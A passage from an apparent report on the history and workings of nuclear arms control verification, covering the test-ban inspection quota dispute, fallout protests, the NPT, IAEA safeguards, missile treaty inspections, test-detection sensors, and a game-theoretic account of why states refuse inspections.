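The two sides then haggled over a yearly quota of inspections. Burr and Montford's documents and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a student newspaper's report from March 1963, give these figures for inspections on Soviet territory:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | about 20 | 3 |
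| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | no number named | none |

An American paper from the Eisenhower years, which the human-rights group ICAAD has put online, insisted that any inspection quota rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". But the quota of 20 came from a decision to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above a certain size, and seismology did not require that fraction. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about verifying limits on AI, Daley (2026) calls the quotas of three and seven political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

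The records support Daley. By 1959, Eisenhower's officials had accepted that no inspection system would be perfect, and wanted only enough inspections to deter cheating. Kennedy privately allowed his negotiator to settle for five inspections a year. But conservatives in the Senate wanted a foolproof system, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full ban because they expected cheating and wanted to go on testing. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get observers into the Soviet Union.

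A misunderstanding made things worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections because he believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be acceptable. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, diplomats met ten times in January 1963 and exchanged lists of seismic stations before the Soviet side ended the talks. The true gap by then was perhaps two inspections a year. Burr and Montford doubt that closing it would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about other parts of the system.

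In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could check with its own instruments. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Yet Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The network that scientists had proposed in 1958, but nobody built, would have made the monitoring about ten times better.

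### What fallout explains about the treaty

Kennedy (1963) opened his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by saying that both sides had enough nuclear power "to destroy the human race several times over". He then gave more modest reasons for the treaty: it would ease tension, end the contamination from atmospheric tests, help to slow the spread of the bomb, and strengthen American security.

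Two changes help explain why the Limited Test Ban Treaty was agreed in the summer of 1963. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments, and the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, which was about to test a nuclear bomb. Fear of fallout cannot explain the timing, because people had been afraid of it since 1954 and the Soviet Union had turned down a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the treaty would help Moscow call China to account when China tested its bomb. The United States also had a selfish reason to sign. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had advised Kennedy in 1962 that a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States because it was ahead in weapons design.

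Fear of fallout better explains the content of the treaty, since it banned the tests that spread debris around the world and allowed the rest. Governments could also detect the banned tests without inspectors, and the evidence does not show how much each reason mattered. But it is hard to see why three governments would have bothered with a ban that barely slowed weapons development if the public had not objected to fallout for nine years.

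### Why the protest faded

The movement collapsed soon after the treaty. Hundreds of delegates had attended the conventions of the Student Peace Union, an anti-testing group, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. The danger remained, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before.

Boyer gives several reasons for the change. Treaties and calmer relations made war seem less likely. Weapons and tests were now out of sight. Officials advertised the benefits of nuclear power, and strategists assured people that each side's ability to destroy the other would keep the peace. Protesters then turned their attention to the Vietnam War. In a 1969 poll, 63 percent of Americans named Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2 percent named nuclear war.

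The treaty and the end of the Cuban crisis fit the dates of the decline better than Vietnam does. The war cannot have started it, because campus protest against the war began in March 1965, when the Student Peace Union was already gone. Kimball and Boese argue that by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, the treaty also reduced the pressure for a full test ban. A movement built on opposition to fallout had little to say about underground tests. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, some of the activists in St. Louis moved on to other kinds of pollution, which suggests that their concern had always been contamination.

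### Surprise attack and the missile gap

The fear of surprise attack also had an obvious remedy, which was to let each side watch the other. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air, so that neither could prepare a large attack unseen. Khrushchev dismissed the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, as spying.

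In November 1958 ten countries, five from each alliance, sent experts to Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western delegates wanted to study methods of observation, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss withdrawing troops and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They went home in December without an agreement. The scientists who had met in Geneva that summer to discuss test detection had a narrower question, which was whether instruments could detect an explosion of a given size. Preventing surprise attack also involved judging intentions, which instruments cannot detect.

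The United States had meanwhile begun photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft without permission. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960, two weeks before a summit in Paris where the leaders were to discuss the number of test-ban inspections. The summit collapsed, so flights meant to guard against surprise attack helped spoil the best chance so far of a test-ban treaty.

The same fear also produced a demand for more missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American politicians and officials warned of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range missiles than the United States. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's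 government still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

*Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, Krepon's history of arms control, describes two American camps that both argued from fear. "Some feared the Bomb, others feared being disadvantaged by the Bomb", he writes. The first camp wanted to get rid of the weapons, and the second wanted to rouse Americans to arm. Both were sincere, and both knew that fear moved listeners. But the second camp had an advantage, because building missiles was much easier than negotiating treaties. A government can order missiles by itself but needs its rival's consent for a treaty.

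Krepon's argument fits the missile gap very well, because people who feared a Soviet attack could always ask for a larger arsenal. It fits fallout less well, because more testing could not protect anyone from fallout. The closest thing to a military response to fallout was the "clean" hydrogen bomb promoted by the physicist Edward Teller, who said that 95 percent of the fallout could be eliminated.

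Fear of surprise attack contributed to some later agreements. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that trusted its defences might be tempted to strike first. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but let both sides put more warheads on each missile.

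### The spread of the bomb

On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that in the 1970s the United States might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. He called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". Only four countries had then tested a bomb. His warning was gloomier than the advice he had received. Five weeks earlier McNamara had written that the expense and international pressure would probably keep many of the countries that could build a bomb from doing so.

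Kennedy hoped that a test ban would discourage new nuclear powers. His own arms control agency expected it to be only a minor obstacle, but thought it would make other measures easier. The limited ban did not stop China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, or France, which went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Fear of the bomb's spread had also led American officials to consider attacking China's nuclear programme. During the test-ban talks in Moscow, Kennedy's envoy tried to find out whether Khrushchev might join in action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

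The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grew out of separate talks. In December 1962 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, asked Britain, France and West Germany to consider an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons to other countries. The Soviet Union was reluctant at first, because it feared a West German bomb and objected to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that might give West Germany a role. The Americans worried more about China. Rusk had already told the Soviet ambassador that their two countries "would both be better off if none of them developed nuclear weapons". Washington let the fleet plan lapse in the mid-1960s, which allowed the American and Soviet governments to agree on a text. The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

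The countries without nuclear weapons gave up the bomb and accepted inspections in return for a recognised right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of help with it. The nuclear powers also promised not to give their weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The bargain was uneven because the disarmament promise had no deadline, numerical targets or inspections.

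Ordinary interest explains the NPT at least as well as the Cuban crisis does. Both superpowers wanted to keep their lead and control their allies, and Kennedy's advisers expected a nuclear China to reduce American influence in Asia. The timing fits the view that the crisis triggered the treaty, since Rusk started his talks within two months of it. But Soviet diplomats had argued in the mid-1950s that a test ban would keep new countries from getting the bomb, and the British prime minister made a similar point in 1959. Officials did not need to believe in the end of the world to support the NPT, and that probably made it easier to reach agreement. By the end of the 1970s, six countries had tested a nuclear device and Israel very probably had the bomb, far fewer countries than Kennedy had feared. The treaty may be part of the reason, along with the expense that McNamara had pointed to and the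 protection that the superpowers gave their allies.

### The freeze, nuclear winter and the missiles in Europe

Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened and members of Ronald Reagan's government talked about fighting one. Campaigners called for a freeze, under which both sides would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article. In polls, 70 percent or more supported a freeze, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one.

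The freeze was a simple demand that covered nearly everything. Satellites and seismic stations could have checked much of it, but a halt to warhead production inside closed factories would have been harder to confirm. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a programme to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered the public another way to relieve its fear. Boyer thinks this undercut the freeze campaign.

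In November 1983 the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and its surroundings. According to *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a Scientific American review of a book by the historian Spencer Weart, the film had one of the largest television audiences up to that time, and the network set up telephone lines to counsel viewers. Reagan had seen the film in October. He wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of a nuclear freeze shared his aim of preventing nuclear war but would probably not have shared his commitment to doing everything possible to have a deterrent.

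A month after the broadcast, *Science* published a study by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues that introduced the term "nuclear winter". They calculated how much sunlight the smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block. In their model, a war of several thousand megatons lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities could bring months of frost. Sagan argued that the superpowers should therefore cut their arsenals below the size that could cause such a disaster.

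Nobody could say where that limit lay, because it depended on how much smoke burning cities would produce and how long it would stay in the air. The model also left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter. Later studies have revived parts of the original claim, and scientists still disagree about the smoke. In 1985 the Defense Department presented the danger of nuclear winter as a further reason for deterrence and missile defence.

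In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it dated from the late 1970s, before the freeze campaign, when the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to install 572 American missiles there from 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981, after huge protests in European cities, Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles. Some of his officials liked the idea because they expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. When the American missiles arrived two years later, the Soviet negotiators walked out.

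Supporters of the protest movement and supporters of the new missiles have both claimed credit for the treaty. *Nuclear Protest Movements* argues that Reagan made his proposals to "steal the thunder" of the protesters and was surprised when the Soviet government accepted. Supporters of the missiles argue that Moscow agreed only because NATO had missiles to trade. Neither the protests nor the missiles were enough by themselves, since both were in place by the end of 1983 and no agreement followed until the Soviet Union had a new leader. Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, wanted to end the arms race, and in February 1987 stopped insisting that a treaty on these missiles also limit Reagan's missile defences.

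The protests still seem to have mattered in two ways. They gave Reagan a reason to propose a complete ban, which Gorbachev later took up. Western disarmament groups also influenced Gorbachev, who paused Soviet nuclear testing at their suggestion. He later said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him too, though a politician's memory of his own motives is weak evidence. The European protesters probably contributed more to the missile treaty than the American freeze campaign did, because a freeze would have left the SS-20s in place.

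### Which fears pointed to a measure

Public warnings clearly helped put limits on the agenda, first over fallout and again in the 1980s. The spread of the bomb worried mainly officials, and no mass movement pressed for the NPT. Eisenhower also had his own reasons for offering Open Skies, since he knew far less about Soviet forces than Khrushchev knew about American ones.

The fears differed most in how much they narrowed the choice of arms control measures. People who feared fallout wanted to end open-air explosions, which other countries could detect. People who feared the spread of the bomb could ask for controls on uranium and plutonium, which inspectors could count. Open Skies would have been a checkable answer to the fear of surprise attack, but like the inspections proposed in 1946, it would also have revealed targets. Fear of nuclear war in general was the most apocalyptic of the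 four and the least help in choosing a measure, because it was a reason to limit every weapon at once. The INF Treaty was specific because the two governments had spent years bargaining over particular missiles. It was also easier to check than a cap, because once all the missiles were gone, any that remained or appeared later would be a violation.

In the test-ban debate, the demand for certainty in verification came mainly from senators and officers who feared that the Soviet Union would gain the lead by cheating, rather than from the people who talked most about catastrophe. McNamara, who was alarmed by the prospect of many nuclear states, would accept imperfect checks. He told his colleagues in April 1963 that the risk to the United States was greater without a test ban than with one. The consultants of 1946 had reasoned in much the same way.

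Opponents of limits could use three of the four fears to support their own policies. They could cite surprise attack as a reason to build missiles, the spread of the bomb as a reason to attack China, and nuclear war as a reason for deterrence and missile defence. The fourth fear, fallout, was much less useful to defenders of testing. They could deny that fallout was dangerous, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for years, or promise cleaner bombs, but they could not argue that more fallout would make children safer.

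## How nuclear verification works and what it has caught

The negotiators of 1963 never learned whether three inspections a year would have been enough, because nobody carried them out. Later agreements provide better evidence. Governments have since run three large verification systems: the IAEA's safeguards on civilian nuclear material, the checks that the United States and Russia made on each other's missiles and bombers, and a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. Inspectors cannot measure everything in any of these systems, so they always have to infer something from what they can measure.

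### Counting uranium and plutonium

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It has to report every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and keep accounts of what each one receives, produces and ships out. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find. Baker describes much of this work as simple. Inspectors count items, measure them, and tip cans to check the weight. They also use radiation detectors, send samples to a laboratory, and check the building against its floor plan for alterations.

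A government could steal from its own stores by taking a lot from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors check many containers quickly and roughly to find any that are missing a lot, and measure a random sample precisely to find any that are missing a little. If a state has removed some plutonium from one can in ten, inspectors who measure 29 cans chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is short, whether the store holds a thousand cans or ten thousand. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection.

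Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the cameras show nothing odd, the last count still holds. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge". When they lose it, they have to measure the material again.

The IAEA must also decide how quickly it needs to notice a theft. In its safeguards glossary, it estimates how long a well-prepared state would take to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The detection goals below come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a critical paper by a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

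| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

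The goals are not especially strict. A state that already had plutonium metal could finish the parts before the month was up, though it would still have to assemble the weapon. Baker also cites critics who think a bomb could be made with between an eighth and a half of a significant quantity. The IAEA may relax its timetable in a state where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

### When a 1 percent error is ten bombs

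Counting works well for fuel rods and sealed cans but less well in a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Accountants there add up what went in, subtract what came out and what remains inside, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The difference is almost never zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong.

Take a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. This is the design capacity of the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). If the measurements have an error of 1 percent, the uncertainty over a year is

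8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, they have to ignore any measured shortfall under about 132 kilograms (1.645 times the uncertainty). A real loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering an alarm. A theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to only about 6 percent. In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did a similar calculation for Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms as the detectable loss.

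Closing the accounts every month would cut the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kilograms, because each balance would cover only a twelfth of the plutonium. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and the figure excludes the error in measuring the plutonium in the pipes at each closing. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a little each month.

So a large plant needs other checks besides accounting. In *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), the safeguards specialists Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved with Rokkasho knew from the start that measurements alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities therefore installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Cameras and radiation detectors follow the spent fuel from the storage pond to the machine that cuts it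 up, and other instruments record the liquid in the tanks. Inspectors have their own laboratory on the site and check the plutonium inside the plant about every ten days instead of waiting for the monthly accounts.

These systems make a theft harder to hide, though they do not make the total much more accurate. Someone who diverted plutonium would have to falsify tank levels, camera pictures and radiation readings so that they all agreed. When they do agree, inspectors infer that the plant is running as its operator declared. That inference is reasonable, but its uncertainty is harder to quantify than a weighing error.

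It was also expensive. The IAEA shared many instruments with the plant's operator or the Japanese government, and then had to pay for ways to prove that nobody had tampered with the data. During testing, air collected around the measuring tubes in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel. This caused false readings, so the operator had to cut away part of the equipment. Ehinger and Johnson mainly advise bringing inspectors in before construction begins.

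Lyman lists several cases in which plants could not account for all their plutonium. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai could not account for about 69 kilograms, most of it apparently stuck inside the equipment. The operator resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the problem public, and then spent $100 million on the clean-up. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that measured plutonium output since 1977 at the reprocessing plant in the same town was 206 kilograms below the estimate. By April the figure was 59 kilograms, and the science ministry blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). In Britain, a broken pipe at the Thorp plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium into a closed part of the building. The plant's accountants noticed first, but only after eight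 months.

Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium left the sites. But the one-month goal was unrealistic at these plants, since the explanations took months or years. Lyman wanted inspectors to accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching a theft, as travellers had accepted stricter airport searches after the attacks of September 2001. This is an example of a graver fear raising the demand for certainty. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a false alarm at a reprocessing plant means accusing a government of making bombs, rather than delaying one airport passenger.

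Baker found no known case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under these agreements. Perhaps inspections deterred states from trying, or perhaps governments that wanted a bomb thought it would be easier to build an undeclared plant.

### Looking for what nobody declared

Iraq took that easier way. It belonged to the NPT and let inspectors into its declared facilities while it worked towards a bomb at secret ones. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They had missed it because the system was designed to check declared material and gave them almost no means of investigating anything else.

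In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that sign it have to report much more, including their uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, usually by wiping a cloth over a surface. Tiny particles may be enough to show that someone has handled processed uranium there. If a state says it can't provide access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

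Inspectors still need to know where to wipe the cloth. Baker concludes that they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites and watch the trade in nuclear equipment. The agencies need the IAEA too, because other governments may not believe an accusation that rests on a rival's secret evidence. False declarations can also help inspectors, since a government that has to give details may contradict itself. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as filtering acid.

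If the IAEA has examined a state under the Additional Protocol and found no sign of diversion or secret nuclear work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA is slow to draw this conclusion, which it infers from finding no signs of a violation. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU said 75 states had a broader conclusion and another 63 had the protocol in force but were still waiting for one.

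The IAEA's verification operation is fairly small, which is a useful comparison for any system built for AI. Baker puts its verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million. In 2024 its inspectors made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to the IAEA (2025).

### Missiles, bombers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1972 agreements on missile launchers and missile defences, known as SALT I, using only national technical means, such as satellites, because the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads are inside, which is one reason the agreements limited launchers rather than warheads.

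The INF Treaty of 1987 added declarations and visits. Each government told the other where its banned missiles were and when it destroyed them, and inspectors went to check. Under this treaty and a later one, START, the two sides also had about 30 foreign monitors living beside each of three missile factories. The monitors never entered the buildings. They guarded a fence and a few gates, measured any load large enough to contain a banned missile, and X-rayed it when measuring was not enough.

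START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to the long-range weapons that mattered most. It counted each missile or bomber of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so anyone who knew the number of launchers could work out the maximum number of warheads. The two sides also exchanged data from missile test flights, which helped each judge how many warheads a new missile could carry. They agreed not to hide these data except in 11 cases a year.

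New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTI, an American nuclear security group. Inspectors could now count the warheads on a missile, though the host country could put soft covers over them to hide their design. The two governments dropped the factory monitoring, which reportedly cost a lot and revealed little. They kept some exchange of flight data, although Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty did not need it. Some senators had insisted on it because they remembered it as important to START.

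Annual quotas under the three treaties ranged from 10 to 28 inspections. New START allowed 18, along with a data exchange twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. The declarations made each visit more useful. A rival has to see most of a country's bases to prove a national total false, but one visit may be enough if the government reports a figure for every base. If a government lied about one base in ten, 18 visits to bases chosen at random would have about an 85 percent chance of reaching at least one false figure, by the same arithmetic as for the plutonium cans. This calculation covers only the listed bases, and satellites and spies had to find any others.

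The Moscow Treaty of 2002, also called SORT, limited deployed warheads but had no verification measures of its own, relying on START's inspections while those lasted. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance after those inspections ended, but that Russia would probably comply anyway because a larger arsenal cost too much. A government can sometimes accept weak checks if it has another reason to expect compliance.

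### Hearing a nuclear test

The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has built a network of about 300 stations, nearly twice as many as the Geneva scientists proposed in 1958. A state declares nothing under this system except its promise not to test, and the sensors do nearly all the work. There are four kinds:

- seismic stations record waves in the ground;
- underwater microphones record sound in the oceans;
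- infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air;
- radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases that an explosion may release.

Analysts work out where a wave began by comparing the times it reached different stations. To trace radioactive particles, they run a model of the winds backwards. A data centre sends the raw measurements and the analysis to member states, so each government can draw its own conclusions. Baker puts the cost of this verification at about $100 million in 2020.

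The network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Most estimates put the first, in 2006, at less than one kiloton, well under the five kilotons that the Geneva scientists hoped to identify. A much smaller explosion could still escape notice, especially one muffled in a large cavity. If the treaty came into force, inspectors could visit a suspicious site, look for radioactive traces and drill for samples, provided that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. But the treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not.

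A ban on all nuclear tests is simpler to check than a limit on their size, which requires measuring each explosion. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the yield of underground explosions. For peaceful explosions close to the cap (engineers had hoped to dig canals with them), the two governments allowed inspectors to bring seismic instruments to the site.

### Detected, but not stopped

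The IAEA failed to detect secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria. All three countries had only the older safeguards agreements. The IAEA concluded that a building in the Syrian desert had "very likely" been a reactor, but only several years after Israel had bombed it.

In North Korea, by contrast, the first inspections after it accepted safeguards in 1992 showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The older system detected this more than ten years before the country's first nuclear test, even though it was not designed to uncover past activity of this kind. Years of negotiation followed, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Inspectors had given the warning that the consultants of 1946 wanted from a control system, but other governments failed to use it.

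The IAEA can do little more than warn. It can report a state to the UN Security Council even without proof that nuclear material was diverted, if the state prevents it from checking. But the NPT specifies no penalties, and the agency's own sanctions are mostly limited to withdrawing technical help and suspending membership rights.

The dispute over the INF Treaty had a similar result. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the American case rested on satellites and other intelligence. Baker tentatively considers the detection adequate but admits that its timing is hard to interpret, because outsiders do not know how long the tests went on before American agencies noticed them or how long officials then waited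 to go public. The accusation did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

In Iran, inspectors acting on tips from other governments used the Additional Protocol to take samples at three undeclared sites, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran had still not given technically credible answers (UN News, 2025). Days later Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

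The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, but it also ended most inspections. The IAEA had previously verified Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. By November 2026, it had been unable to account for that stock for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the attack began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

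In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. It told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not continue while the United States was threatening another attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. So the two governments that bombed Iran's sites because of their suspicions now know less about its uranium than they did before.

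### A clean record with few tests

Baker's best-known finding is that the strongest widely used verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. These systems are the older safeguards agreement together with the Additional Protocol; the INF, START and New START systems for missiles; and the international sensor network for nuclear tests. Each detected every serious violation publicly known to have occurred under it.

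There were very few violations to detect. Baker found one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, and one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties. A system that missed half of all violations would still have a one in four chance of catching the first two. North Korea's six explosions were a better test of the sensor network, but North Korea announced them and made no great effort to hide them. The strongest suspected case of a culprit going undetected dates from 1979, long before the network existed, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that may have been a nuclear test.

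Judging verification by its "strongest" systems also makes its record look better than it is. Governments improved safeguards after Iraq, and the failure now counts against the older version. That is a fair way to judge the methods, but someone designing a new system should expect its first version to resemble the safeguards of 1980 more than those of today. States also choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. A government planning a secret bomb can decline to sign it, or stop applying it as Iran did, and neither choice counts as a failure to detect.

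Programmes kept perfectly secret would not appear either. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few of them. Most governments that build a bomb want others to know, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Both reasons apply better to finished bombs than to abandoned programmes. Even so, it is impressive that no country is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while belonging to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Members that wanted one gave up, were stopped, or left the treaty before acquiring it.

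### The treaties in 2026

Most of the checks between the United States and Russia have ended. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 and stopped the inspections and notifications, which left the American government less certain about Russia's arsenal. The government later assessed that Russia may have exceeded the treaty's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

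New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that month that no talks on a new treaty were under way. The two largest nuclear arsenals are therefore under no binding limit for the first time in decades.

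The NPT remains in force, but its members could not agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can rebuild the old system of treaties between two superpowers now that China is becoming a third. The test-ban treaty's sensors are still running, although the treaty has never come into force.

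## Why states refuse inspections that would work

Governments often refuse inspections that would work. In 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections a year, and Iran has kept the IAEA away from its bombed sites since 2025. A government that refuses is sometimes hiding a violation, but a base or factory also contains many other things that a rival would like to see.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) think governments refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also work out how to attack it. Their theory is meant to explain why rivals pay to arm when they could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would lead to and keep the money. The usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete because a government could remove that fear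 by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

### The least access and the most

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state needs enough access to have a good chance of catching a violation, since otherwise the other state would do better by cheating. They call this the transparency requirement. But the watched state can't safely give so much access that its rival learns enough to prefer attacking, or starting an arms race, to keeping the agreement. They call this the security requirement. A deal is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the watched state can safely give.

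A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that country B would gain 60 points by arming in secret, but would lose 40 points if country A caught it and withdrew the benefits of the deal. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

40*p* ≥ 60(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.6

A needs a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, but its satellites give it only 30 percent, so it needs inspectors. Keeping the agreement is worth 40 points to A, and attacking B with what the satellites show is worth 20. Inspectors also see B's defences, so every 10 percentage points they add to the chance of detection make an attack worth 5 points more. At 70 percent, attacking is worth as much to A as keeping the agreement, so B can allow inspections only up to that level. A deal is therefore possible between 60 and 70 percent.

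Now suppose B's factory shares a site with its air-defence headquarters, and each additional 10 percentage points raises the value of an attack by 10 points. B can then allow at most 50 percent. A still needs 60 percent, so they cannot reach a deal, even if B does not intend to cheat.

| Situation | Detection A needs | Most that B can allow | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory on its own site | 60% | 70% | Yes |
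| Factory beside air-defence headquarters | 60% | 50% | No |
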